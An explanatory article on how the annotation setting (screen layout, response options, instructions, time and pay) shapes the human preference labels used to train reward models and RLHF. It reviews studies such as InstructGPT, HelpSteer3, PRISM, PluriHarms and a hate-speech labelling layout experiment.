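# How annotation setting and interface shape the human judgments used to train AI

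## How a preference label is collected and used

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers then adjust the models' behaviour, partly with human judgments. Most commonly, a person called an annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The recorded judgment is called a preference label. A rating of a single answer is also a preference label if the developer derives comparisons from it.

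The annotation setting consists of the annotation instrument (the screens, questions, instructions and response options) together with the pace of work, the pay and annotators' idea of who will use their labels. A setting effect is a systematic difference in the labels given to the same items, caused by a difference in setting. Survey researchers have studied such effects in opinion polls for decades, but their size in AI training data is a newer question. Following one label from the screen to the finished model shows why these effects matter.

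### From a request to a click

Suppose a user tells an AI to write an email asking their landlord to repair a leaking tap. Answer A is four plain sentences. Answer B is three paragraphs long, sets a deadline and cites a clause from a lease the user never mentioned. There is no answer key for a request like this, so developers ask people which answer is better.

The best-known public account of how AI developers collect preference labels is now dated. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's test page.

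For each prompt, a contractor received between four and nine outputs. The contractor first reviewed them one at a time, with the instruction on the left of the screen and the output on the right. For each output, the contractor rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes/no questions, such as whether the output gave harmful advice. On a later page, the contractor sorted all the outputs into columns from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged contractors to put outputs in the same column when their quality seemed similar.

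OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Labellers might well have tolerated the invented lease clause in answer B under the first instruction and rejected the email because of it under the second.

### What is known of current practice

Much less is public about the models people use now. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Developers typically buy labels from vendors. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Outsiders normally don't see the detailed instructions for this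 work. Developers also use AI-generated preferences, and the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

The largest recent public datasets come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. One of them, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They rated both responses on five scales, then either picked one of six grades, from "much better" for the first response to "much better" for the second, or marked neither as valid. They also wrote a sentence or two of justification. The grades did not include a tie, and under the guidelines, annotators who considered two responses equal were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

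The researchers then discarded every pair that any annotator had called invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments closest to each other, discarded the pair if even those were too far apart, and otherwise rounded the average to a whole number. They left pairs that rounded to zero out of reward-model training. If one annotator finds the short landlord email slightly better (−1) and two find the long one slightly better (+1 each), the average is a third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is left out even though two of the three annotators preferred the long email.

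Labeling interfaces still vary considerably across smaller projects. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two responses side by side on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The 16 annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) chose between two buttons, with no middle option, and had to give the main reason for their choice. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators scored each response separately before comparing them, much as InstructGPT's contractors did four years earlier.

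### The stored record and the reward model

The record used in training usually contains only the prompt, the preferred answer, and the other answer. A ranking of four outputs yields six such pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in their labeling interface but dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. Lambert notes that developers also commonly collect degrees of preference and then reduce them to chosen and rejected, so "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" become the same record.

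From these records the developer trains a reward model. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

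If answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% probability that an annotator picks A. The probability would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 88% if they differed by 2. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%.

Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to fit the annotators' choices. For every record, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a click on A and 1.31 for a click on B. Training changes the reward model to lower the total penalty across all records. If 73 of 100 annotators picked A, the total for this pair is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Few pairs get 100 labels, so the reward model has to learn from thousands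 of other pairs what tends to make annotators choose an answer.

Fitting this formula means assuming, as Lambert explains, that each answer has an underlying strength and that annotators' choices reflect it with some noise. The formula has no term for the setting, so the score difference between the two emails is assumed to be the same whether the annotator had ten seconds or ten minutes, saw A on the left or on the right, and could or could not call a tie. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert rejects the premise outright, arguing that preferences drift over time and depend on framing.

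### The trained model

In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score whenever an answer became more probable than it had been under the starting model, to limit how much training reinforced the reward model's mistakes. They set the penalty low, at about 0.05 points for an answer that had become ten times as probable.

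This stage used roughly 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the outputs in place of the contractors. The contractors' earlier labels still had a large effect. Annotators preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Part of that gain came from example answers the contractors wrote, and a further part came from the preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had been fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. Those preferences were also stated on a particular screen under particular instructions.

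### How people arrive at an answer

In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) urge AI developers to learn from survey methodology and set out its standard four-step account of how people answer a question. People comprehend the question and its options, retrieve relevant information from memory, integrate that information into an answer, and map the answer onto one of the options. They can also return to an earlier step, for instance when the list of options changes how they read the question.

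The account was developed for survey questions, so applying it to chatbot answers is an extrapolation, but it fits the two emails rather well. Comprehension covers the request, both emails and the question. One annotator may read "better" as better written, another as more likely to get the tap repaired. In retrieval, the annotator recalls whatever seems relevant, such as the guidelines, some experience of landlords, and the fact that the user said nothing about a lease. An annotator who forgets that fact will miss the worst fault in B. In integration, the annotator weighs B's thoroughness against its invention and A's brevity, with no fixed rule for trading one off against another. In mapping, the last stage, an annotator who thinks A is safer but B more impressive has to turn that into "A slightly better", or into "A" if the form has only two buttons.

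All this takes effort, and some people save effort by giving an answer that is merely good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. A respondent may choose the first reasonable option without considering the rest. Eye-tracking studies cited by Eckman and colleagues found that people do not read every option when a question asks them to tick all that apply, and other survey research found that respondents tend to skip instructions. An annotator could satisfice by comparing only the opening lines of the two emails, or by assuming the longer one is more thorough. NVIDIA's guidelines run to several pages, so annotators probably don't all apply every guideline to every pair.

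### Where labelling resembles a survey

On screen, an annotation task looks much like a survey, with a question, a few closed options and a button. But survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when the questions run out, whereas annotators judge similar items repeatedly, often until they choose to stop. Respondents mostly report on themselves, while annotators mostly judge things such as photographs or news articles. A pollster may use the answers to estimate the share of US adults without health insurance, whereas a developer uses the labels to find patterns that predict the labels of items nobody has labelled.

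How far survey findings carry over therefore depends on the task. If an annotator overlooks a bicycle in a photograph, someone else can check. "Which email is better?" is much nearer to an opinion question. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) separates such subjective feedback from objective annotation and describes opinion questions as particularly vulnerable to distortion. Repetition is harder to allow for, because an annotator on the two-hundredth pair may be more practised or more bored than any survey respondent gets. The developer's purpose also changes which errors do harm. Scattered mistakes on single items are tolerable, but a reward model is built to find patterns, so it may learn mistakes that correlate with some feature of the answers, such as length.

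Three kinds of evidence help show how setting affects preference labels, and they deserve different weight. Experiments on preference labels for AI are the most direct. In experiments on other labelling tasks, such as marking hate speech, people also make repeated judgments about something other than themselves, but they usually don't make open-ended comparisons of two answers. Survey research is by far the oldest and largest body of work, but conclusions about annotators can only be inferred from it.

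### Random error and systematic shifts

Suppose ratings of email A scatter randomly around 5 on a seven-point scale. The average of 100 ratings will be close to 5, and collecting more ratings will reduce the remaining random error. If the page layout also raises every rating by half a point, the average will be near 5.5 with either 100 ratings or 100,000. Collecting more labels on the same page does not remove this systematic shift.

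When annotators make choices instead of giving ratings, random error does affect the fitted scores. In the earlier example, 73% prefer A. If one click in ten lands on the wrong button by accident, about 68% of the records will favour A, and the fitted score difference will drop from 1 to a little under 0.8. Accidents of this kind weaken the measured preference without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half the clicks, but a shift towards one side can reverse it.

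In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat each label as a measurement that combines a true value and an error. They divide the error into parts due to the item (an ambiguous sentence), the annotator (a habit of strictness) and the occasion (tiredness, a noisy room). They tried this on 500 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, with four annotators per item and a second round two months later. Errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds. Four people are too few for a firm estimate of the variation between annotators, but the result is evidence against treating all label error as random.

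This sort of analysis can miss a setting effect. If every annotator uses the same screen, its influence is common to all the labels, and the analysis treats that influence as part of the true value. Agreement between annotators, the usual check on quality, has the same weakness. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89, helped by the removal of outlying judgments. Either figure could have occurred even if the setting had shifted everyone's judgments in the same way. To find such a shift, researchers have to vary the setting and keep the items the same.

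### The parts of the annotation setting

Lambert describes the design of preference interfaces as more art than science, because researchers have not properly studied how subtle changes affect users.

| Part of the setting | What can differ | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and order | Position of the answers, one at a time or together, sequence of items | Annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* saw the query on top and two neutrally labelled reports side by side |
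| Response format | Ratings or rankings, number of grades, a tie option | Annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale without a tie, according to Lambert |
| Wording and instructions | The question, the criteria and their priority | Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive |
| Background and suggested answers | Reference material, hints, labels filled in beforehand | Annotators in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* saw a model's analysis of what the user wanted |
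| Time and workload | Deadlines, length of a session, number of items | The InstructGPT screen displayed a running clock and a page count |
| Pay | Amount, basis, bonuses | Scale AI, which supplied annotators to Wang and colleagues, sets pay by project, expertise and regional living costs |
| Mode | Web form, voice, telephone, face to face | ChatGPT users have compared two answers inside the app itself |
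| Perceived audience and purpose | Who annotators think will see or use the labels | Annotators for Wang and colleagues consented to the use of their data for training models |

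## Whether annotators have a settled preference to report

How much a setting can shift preference labels depends partly on how much of a preference people have before anyone asks them. Someone who firmly prefers the shorter of two emails to a landlord should pick it whether it appears on the left or the right of the screen, but someone who has never thought about what makes such an email good may be swayed by smaller things, such as its position. Survey researchers have argued about this since the 1960s, and the debate now extends to AI training data.

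### Where an answer comes from

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that Converse thought many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator comparing two equally good replies to "thanks" is in a similar position, because they have to click an answer even if they prefer neither reply.

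The psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences in 1995. People often have relevant values and tastes but no ready-made ranking of the options in front of them, so they form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. In a well-known demonstration, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

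*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposed that this happens because people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from those that happen to be on their mind. Suppose an annotator holds ten considerations about the two emails. Six favour A, which is brief, polite and true, and four favour B, which is thorough and firm. If the answer depends on a single consideration, and each is equally likely to come to mind, the annotator picks A 60% of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, the annotator picks A two times out of three. If all ten come to mind, the annotator always picks A.

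If a line is added to the page reminding annotators to look out for invented facts, they will think of the lease clause more often, and those who consider only one thing might pick A 80% of the time. The reminder affects which of their values annotators use without changing the values themselves.

Inconsistent answers can still be informative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer could defensibly train on. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score difference of about 1.1. They object to two other cases. In the first, a non-attitude, the annotator has no preference. In the second, answers vary with wording or order, and a reward model should not learn that variation.

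People whose answers shift this way may still have a preference, because what a person wants on one issue sometimes depends on what happens on another. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* reports two survey experiments in which such preferences explained changes in people's answers with question order.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Psychologists who study measurement use the term non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

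Each of these annotators may have a settled preference. The one who values information may pick the long email today and again next month, so asking twice would not reveal the problem. Researchers have to look for it in other ways, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question or testing whether particular items work differently in different groups.

The setting still matters for annotators with settled preferences. If the instructions define "helpful" as "likely to get the tap repaired", such an annotator may choose a different email. The right response to disagreement also depends on its source. A developer might train models that suit different users if annotators value different things, but should rewrite the question if they only understood a word differently.

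### Similar items with different scores

In most preference datasets, no annotator judges the same item twice, so the data can't be used to measure how stable the labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two datasets that allow at least some comparison.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children marked the top. Participants saw no answers to the requests, so their ratings are evidence from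 a related task and not strictly preference labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and they measured how closely two lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which does not. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

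The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The discrepancy may arise partly because an opening message in PRISM drew up to four answers from different models. That allows up to six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 across the dataset, so the larger pool could consist mostly of different answers to the same message. If so, a 15-point gap usually means only that the annotator preferred one answer to another. The median of 56% is also much closer to the larger pool's rate than to 20%.

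### The 44 repeated answers

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 in which one annotator had given two different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" when the message was "Hello".

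The researchers then sorted the cases by what they thought had caused them. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, the model declined to judge whether Kanye West is a good role model, and an annotator scored the answer 87 and 54. The annotator may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness. In one, an annotator gave 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's message. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

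These proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, as the researchers acknowledge, because all 44 cases were selected for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. The sorting is also partly circular. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had judged in advance that people are unlikely to hold preferences about such content.

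PRISM's scores may also depend on which other answers were shown. Participants rated the opening answers together, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation, so each score also helped choose the model. A participant might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones, but much less beside three from models they would rather talk to. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the message, the answer and the model, but not the other answers on the screen. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers to keep scores in one conversation from depending on those in another, and they concede that the scale adds noise to each person's ratings.

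After the opening turn, participants saw two answers at a time, both from the model they had chosen. A model can produce the same short reply twice, so some of these "repeats" may have appeared on screen together. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies to a thank-you message. The reply mentioned tips on investing money, so both copies probably came from the same conversation, and perhaps from the same turn. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of 50. Perhaps some participants scored one copy and left the other at the midpoint, although nobody has checked this.

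Giving scores of 100 and 50 to identical texts shown side by side would also be odd, but we would learn little from it about whether preferences change over time. I think the 44 cases are good evidence that a slider score can reflect a lot besides a judgment of the text, but weak evidence of what else it reflects.

### Requests that differ mainly in wording

The PluriHarms comparison uses only seven pairs of requests, each rated by most of the 100 annotators. In four pairs, the requests differed in ways that ought to affect the rating, such as the age of a child. Ghafouri and colleagues treated the two requests in each of the other three pairs as equivalent.

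| What both requests were about | Average harm rating of each | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app, for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and a score of 0 to a request for a plan to maximize reactor power output by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

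More than a fifth of annotators changed their rating of the app requests by over 30 points, but the two averages are almost the same because some people moved up and others down. The average for the reactor requests moved by 15 points. Only the reactor result resembles a setting effect, though the wording that changed was in the item being rated rather than in the question about it. Readers may also doubt that the two reactor requests are equivalent, because "Maximize reactor power output" could be read as an engineer's goal and a single researcher decided which pairs matched.

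The Goldman Sachs pair looks very stable, but nearly everyone rated both requests close to zero, which left little room for a difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also did their own survey of 15 people, using two reworded pairs of requests. The wording significantly changed the ratings in one pair but not the other.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. To measure consistency, they grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how widely each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance in the same annotator's ratings of random sets of requests. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated requests.

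None of this involves rating the same thing twice. To cover the whole range of harm, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from benign to clearly harmful, and chose a final set with many borderline cases. An annotator who gives a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 90 will have high variance in that theme, while one who gives everything 90 will have none. The first counts as less consistent but may have read more carefully.

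Annotators below the median ratio gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of annotators above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, but the limits of the 0 to 100 scale could produce at least part of this pattern. Ratings that average 50 can have a standard deviation as high as 50, if half are 0 and half are 100, while ratings that average 90 can't have one above 30. Strict annotators will therefore tend to look consistent in themes full of harmful requests. Dividing by each person's overall variance does not fully correct for this, because that variance also reflects ratings of harmless requests, which a strict annotator may have placed near 0.

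The size of the effect also needs correcting. The two halves of the annotators differ by 13.2 points, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 that the abstract reports.

The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, removing the less consistent half flipped 11.3% of verdicts. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Panels of five also differ by chance, and the researchers don't report how often two panels from the same pool would disagree.

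The choice of annotators affects borderline verdicts, but the analysis does not show that the annotators it would filter out lacked real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Another way to check whether a preference is real is to ask annotators for their reasons, as NVIDIA did. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how reliable such explanations are by adapting a psychology experiment. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

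Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single answer on a new page, said it was the one they had selected, and asked them why. Four times per participant, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps (9%). One person chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rival answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

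This is good evidence that people have limited insight into their reasons, or at least that they will readily supply reasons for a choice they did not make. It is not evidence that the original choice was wrong, because the swap happened after the click and Wu never asked participants to judge the same pair again. People can have sensible reasons for preferring an answer and still be bad at reconstructing them a moment later. Of the 200 explanations, 69 (34.5%) still fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen. Another 42 (21%) drew on the swapped text, and 71 were too vague to match with either.

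Some participants may have noticed a swap without reporting it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation said so, and nine participants who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. A paid participant who suspects a fault in the website may prefer to fill in the box and move on. Many of the pairs were also probably similar in quality, which makes a swap easy to miss. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, barely more than chance.

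Wu presents the result as a threat to training data, arguing that an annotator who does not object lets a corrupted label through. But ordinary annotation software does not swap people's answers, so the result applies more directly to quality control. A fluent justification is weak evidence that the annotator had a settled preference, or that the stated reason produced the choice.

### Instability that better questions do not remove

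In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject two explanations for unstable answers, that people have no opinions and that researchers ask bad questions. In most of their surveys, participants chose between two options described by lists of attributes, such as two political candidates. After a few similar questions, they were asked the first one again. This task looks more like comparing two AI answers than most survey questions do, but applying the results to annotators is still an inference.

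Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of participants changed their answer when asked the same question again, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin. They seem to have forgotten the question rather than reconsidered their answer, since none of the 9,472 participants in an earlier study with the same design mentioned seeing a repeated question. A 1948 study found similar rates when it asked people about their vote twice, a month apart, with between 11% and 33% changing their answer.

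Jenke and King then tried to lower the rate. They took four questions from a major American election survey and randomly assigned people to the original wording or an improved one. None of the improvements changed the rate significantly. They also put the same preparatory question first both times they asked a question, so that people would have the same considerations in mind, but this made almost no difference.

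They don't believe missing opinions explain the rest, because decades of surveys have found systematic, repeatable patterns in what people think, and because deliberate attempts to change people's minds usually fail. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decisions. In one test they told participants there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country, and had them vote in four contests. Anyone who followed the odds would have picked A every time, but 45% did not. Across eight such experiments, the share who did not averaged 50.5%. Some participants may have split their votes on purpose, so these figures may reflect more than randomness, but an unclear question or an unknown preference can hardly explain them.

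If a person picks A with probability p each time, the chance that two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). An 87% chance of picking A would produce the 23% rate, so everyone might have a strong but slightly unreliable preference. The rate would be the same if 46% of people chose at random and the other 54% always gave the same answer. Two answers per person aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so Jenke and King's argument against non-attitudes has to rest on their other evidence.

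The formula also shows that a setting can have a large effect on annotators' answers without changing how often an annotator's two answers differ. Suppose annotators pick email A with a probability of 60%, and a new layout lowers this to 40%. The chance that an annotator's two answers differ is 48% under both layouts, but the majority has switched to B. Jenke and King make the same point about survey questions, noting that adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion could shift both answers equally. Their own preparatory questions shifted people's answers, but each person's two answers differed about as often as before.

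The setting can still affect the amount of randomness, even if that randomness is "intrinsic". According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the same study found that instability was near 50% when people had two seconds to answer and 26% when they had six. People who said they were very preoccupied with other matters were 13 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves than those who were not.

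### When a shift counts as an error

If a new layout changes one label in ten, which layout produced the better labels depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time for. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, because OpenAI favoured contractors who agreed with its researchers. Here a setting effect is an error if it moves labels away from what the developer would have chosen. Instructions that override an annotator's personal taste are working as intended. It hardly matters whether annotators have settled preferences, as long as they can apply the developer's judgment.

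Annotators who provide evidence tell the developer something the developer does not already know. For a question of fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, the better setting is the one that yields more correct answers. Annotators may also provide evidence about opinion, such as whether a community would find a joke offensive. If people form that opinion while answering, two reasonable annotation pages may produce different results, and the developer has no independent record to check them against. One possible standard is to prefer the setting closest to the one where people would encounter the joke.

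When annotators act as an authority, they settle a question because they are a representative group, much as a legislature does. Coyne suggests this role for politically controversial matters, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or decline to answer. There may be no correct answer to compare the labels with, but some effects of the setting would still be faults. If annotators favoured whichever answer came first, the page designer would be making part of a decision that belonged to the group. Background information or more time might also change the labels, but that could be a legitimate way for the group to decide.

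Developers rarely tell annotators which role to take. Coyne points to InstructGPT's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably apply it by following company policy, personal conviction or community standards, and Coyne suspects that this ambiguity contributes to the low agreement in many datasets. He recommends collecting a separate judgment on each quality and giving annotators a suitable role for each. Until developers do that, even a small change of wording could lead annotators to take on a different role and so change what their labels measure.

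## Screen layout and the order of items

Rearranging the annotation page can change the labels, even if the instructions stay the same. Much of the experimental evidence comes from hate speech labelling.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested five screen layouts for asking whether a tweet contains hate speech or offensive language. They drew 3,000 tweets from an older collection of 25,000, deliberately including some that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one layout. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then judged up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received three judgments in each layout, and the researchers had 44,900 judgments after dropping 100 corrupted ones.

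| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
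| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

The single screen produced the fewest hate speech and offensive language labels. Compared with the single screen, the share of hate speech labels was 6.7 percentage points, or a quarter, higher in the layout with the most such labels. For offensive language, the equivalent difference was 7.4 points. Annotators were randomly assigned to layouts and the tweets were the same, so the differences are an effect of the setting.

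The order of the two questions mattered less. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, they marked fewer tweets for whichever category came second, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. When they answered both questions about a tweet before moving on, the share marked as hate speech was 1.4 points lower if that question came second, and order made almost no difference for offensive language.

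That 1.4-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks in the paper. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 5.93, but the published shares give a t of only about 2 if every judgment is independent. Accounting for the similarity between judgments by the same person would normally lower it further. The same calculation gives a t of about 6 for the 4.6-point difference, so that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

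Labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. Kern and colleagues took the most common of the three judgments each tweet received in a layout as its label, then compared the layouts' labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between pairs of layouts, alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Some of this disagreement is not due to layout, because two panels of three people would differ even if they saw the same page, and the experiment had only one panel per layout. Still, the single screen's labels for offensive language differed most from the rest, with an alpha of 0.63 to 0.66 against the other layouts, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 among those layouts.

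### Whether separate screens give better labels

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on each layout's labels. They used BERT, a small language model by current standards, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on marked and unmarked tweets. Guessing would score 50%. Models trained on single-screen labels did worst at predicting offensive language, two to three points behind the rest. For hate speech, they came fourth of five by balanced accuracy but narrowly first by another common measure of how well a model ranks marked tweets above unmarked ones.

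The models' predictions also differed. On offensive language, agreement among the predictions of the four models from the split layouts had an alpha of 0.86 to 0.90, but their agreement with those of the single-screen model was only 0.68 to 0.75.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence that developers should split their questions across screens, even for offensive language. Nobody knows which of these tweets are really offensive, so the figures only measure how well a model predicts the labels of other annotators in the same experiment. If a page led everyone to make the same mistake, the labels could be very predictable but wrong. The test set also pooled all five layouts, so four-fifths of its labels came from split screens, where annotators marked more tweets as offensive.

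The mix of test labels can't be the whole explanation, because the single-screen models also did worst when Kern and colleagues tested them on single-screen labels. In general, models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on. If they had learned a distinct idea of hate speech from each layout, they should have done best on labels from that layout. The layouts may instead have mainly changed how readily or carelessly people ticked a box.

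Some of the extra marks on split screens may be departures from the instructions rather than offensive language that the single screen caused annotators to miss. Annotators read that offensive language is highly offensive but "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", and then saw an example of a tweet containing both. Someone who took the definition literally would usually mark a hateful tweet as hateful only, but this is easier to forget on a screen with only the offensive-language question than on one that shows both boxes.

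Kern and colleagues suggest something similar, which they call distinction bias, where people who see two categories together examine the difference between them too closely. Whether they look too closely depends on what the developer wanted. Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly better than the others and recommend using several.

### Ticking one box and moving on

Satisficing is another possible reason for the low numbers on the single screen. An annotator who has found one suitable box can tick it and move on, but a category is harder to skip when it has its own yes/no question. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies of tick-all-that-apply questions that fit this explanation. Per 100 tweets, annotators made about 78 marks on the single screen and 87 to 91 in the split layouts.

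Hate speech, the first box on the list, fell 4 points below the average of the split layouts, and offensive language fell 6 points below. If people had stopped at the first box that applied, only the later box should have been ticked less often. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a sixth layout with the boxes reversed, which would have helped to separate these explanations. A direct yes/no question might also inflate the count, if annotators take it as a hint that the answer is often yes.

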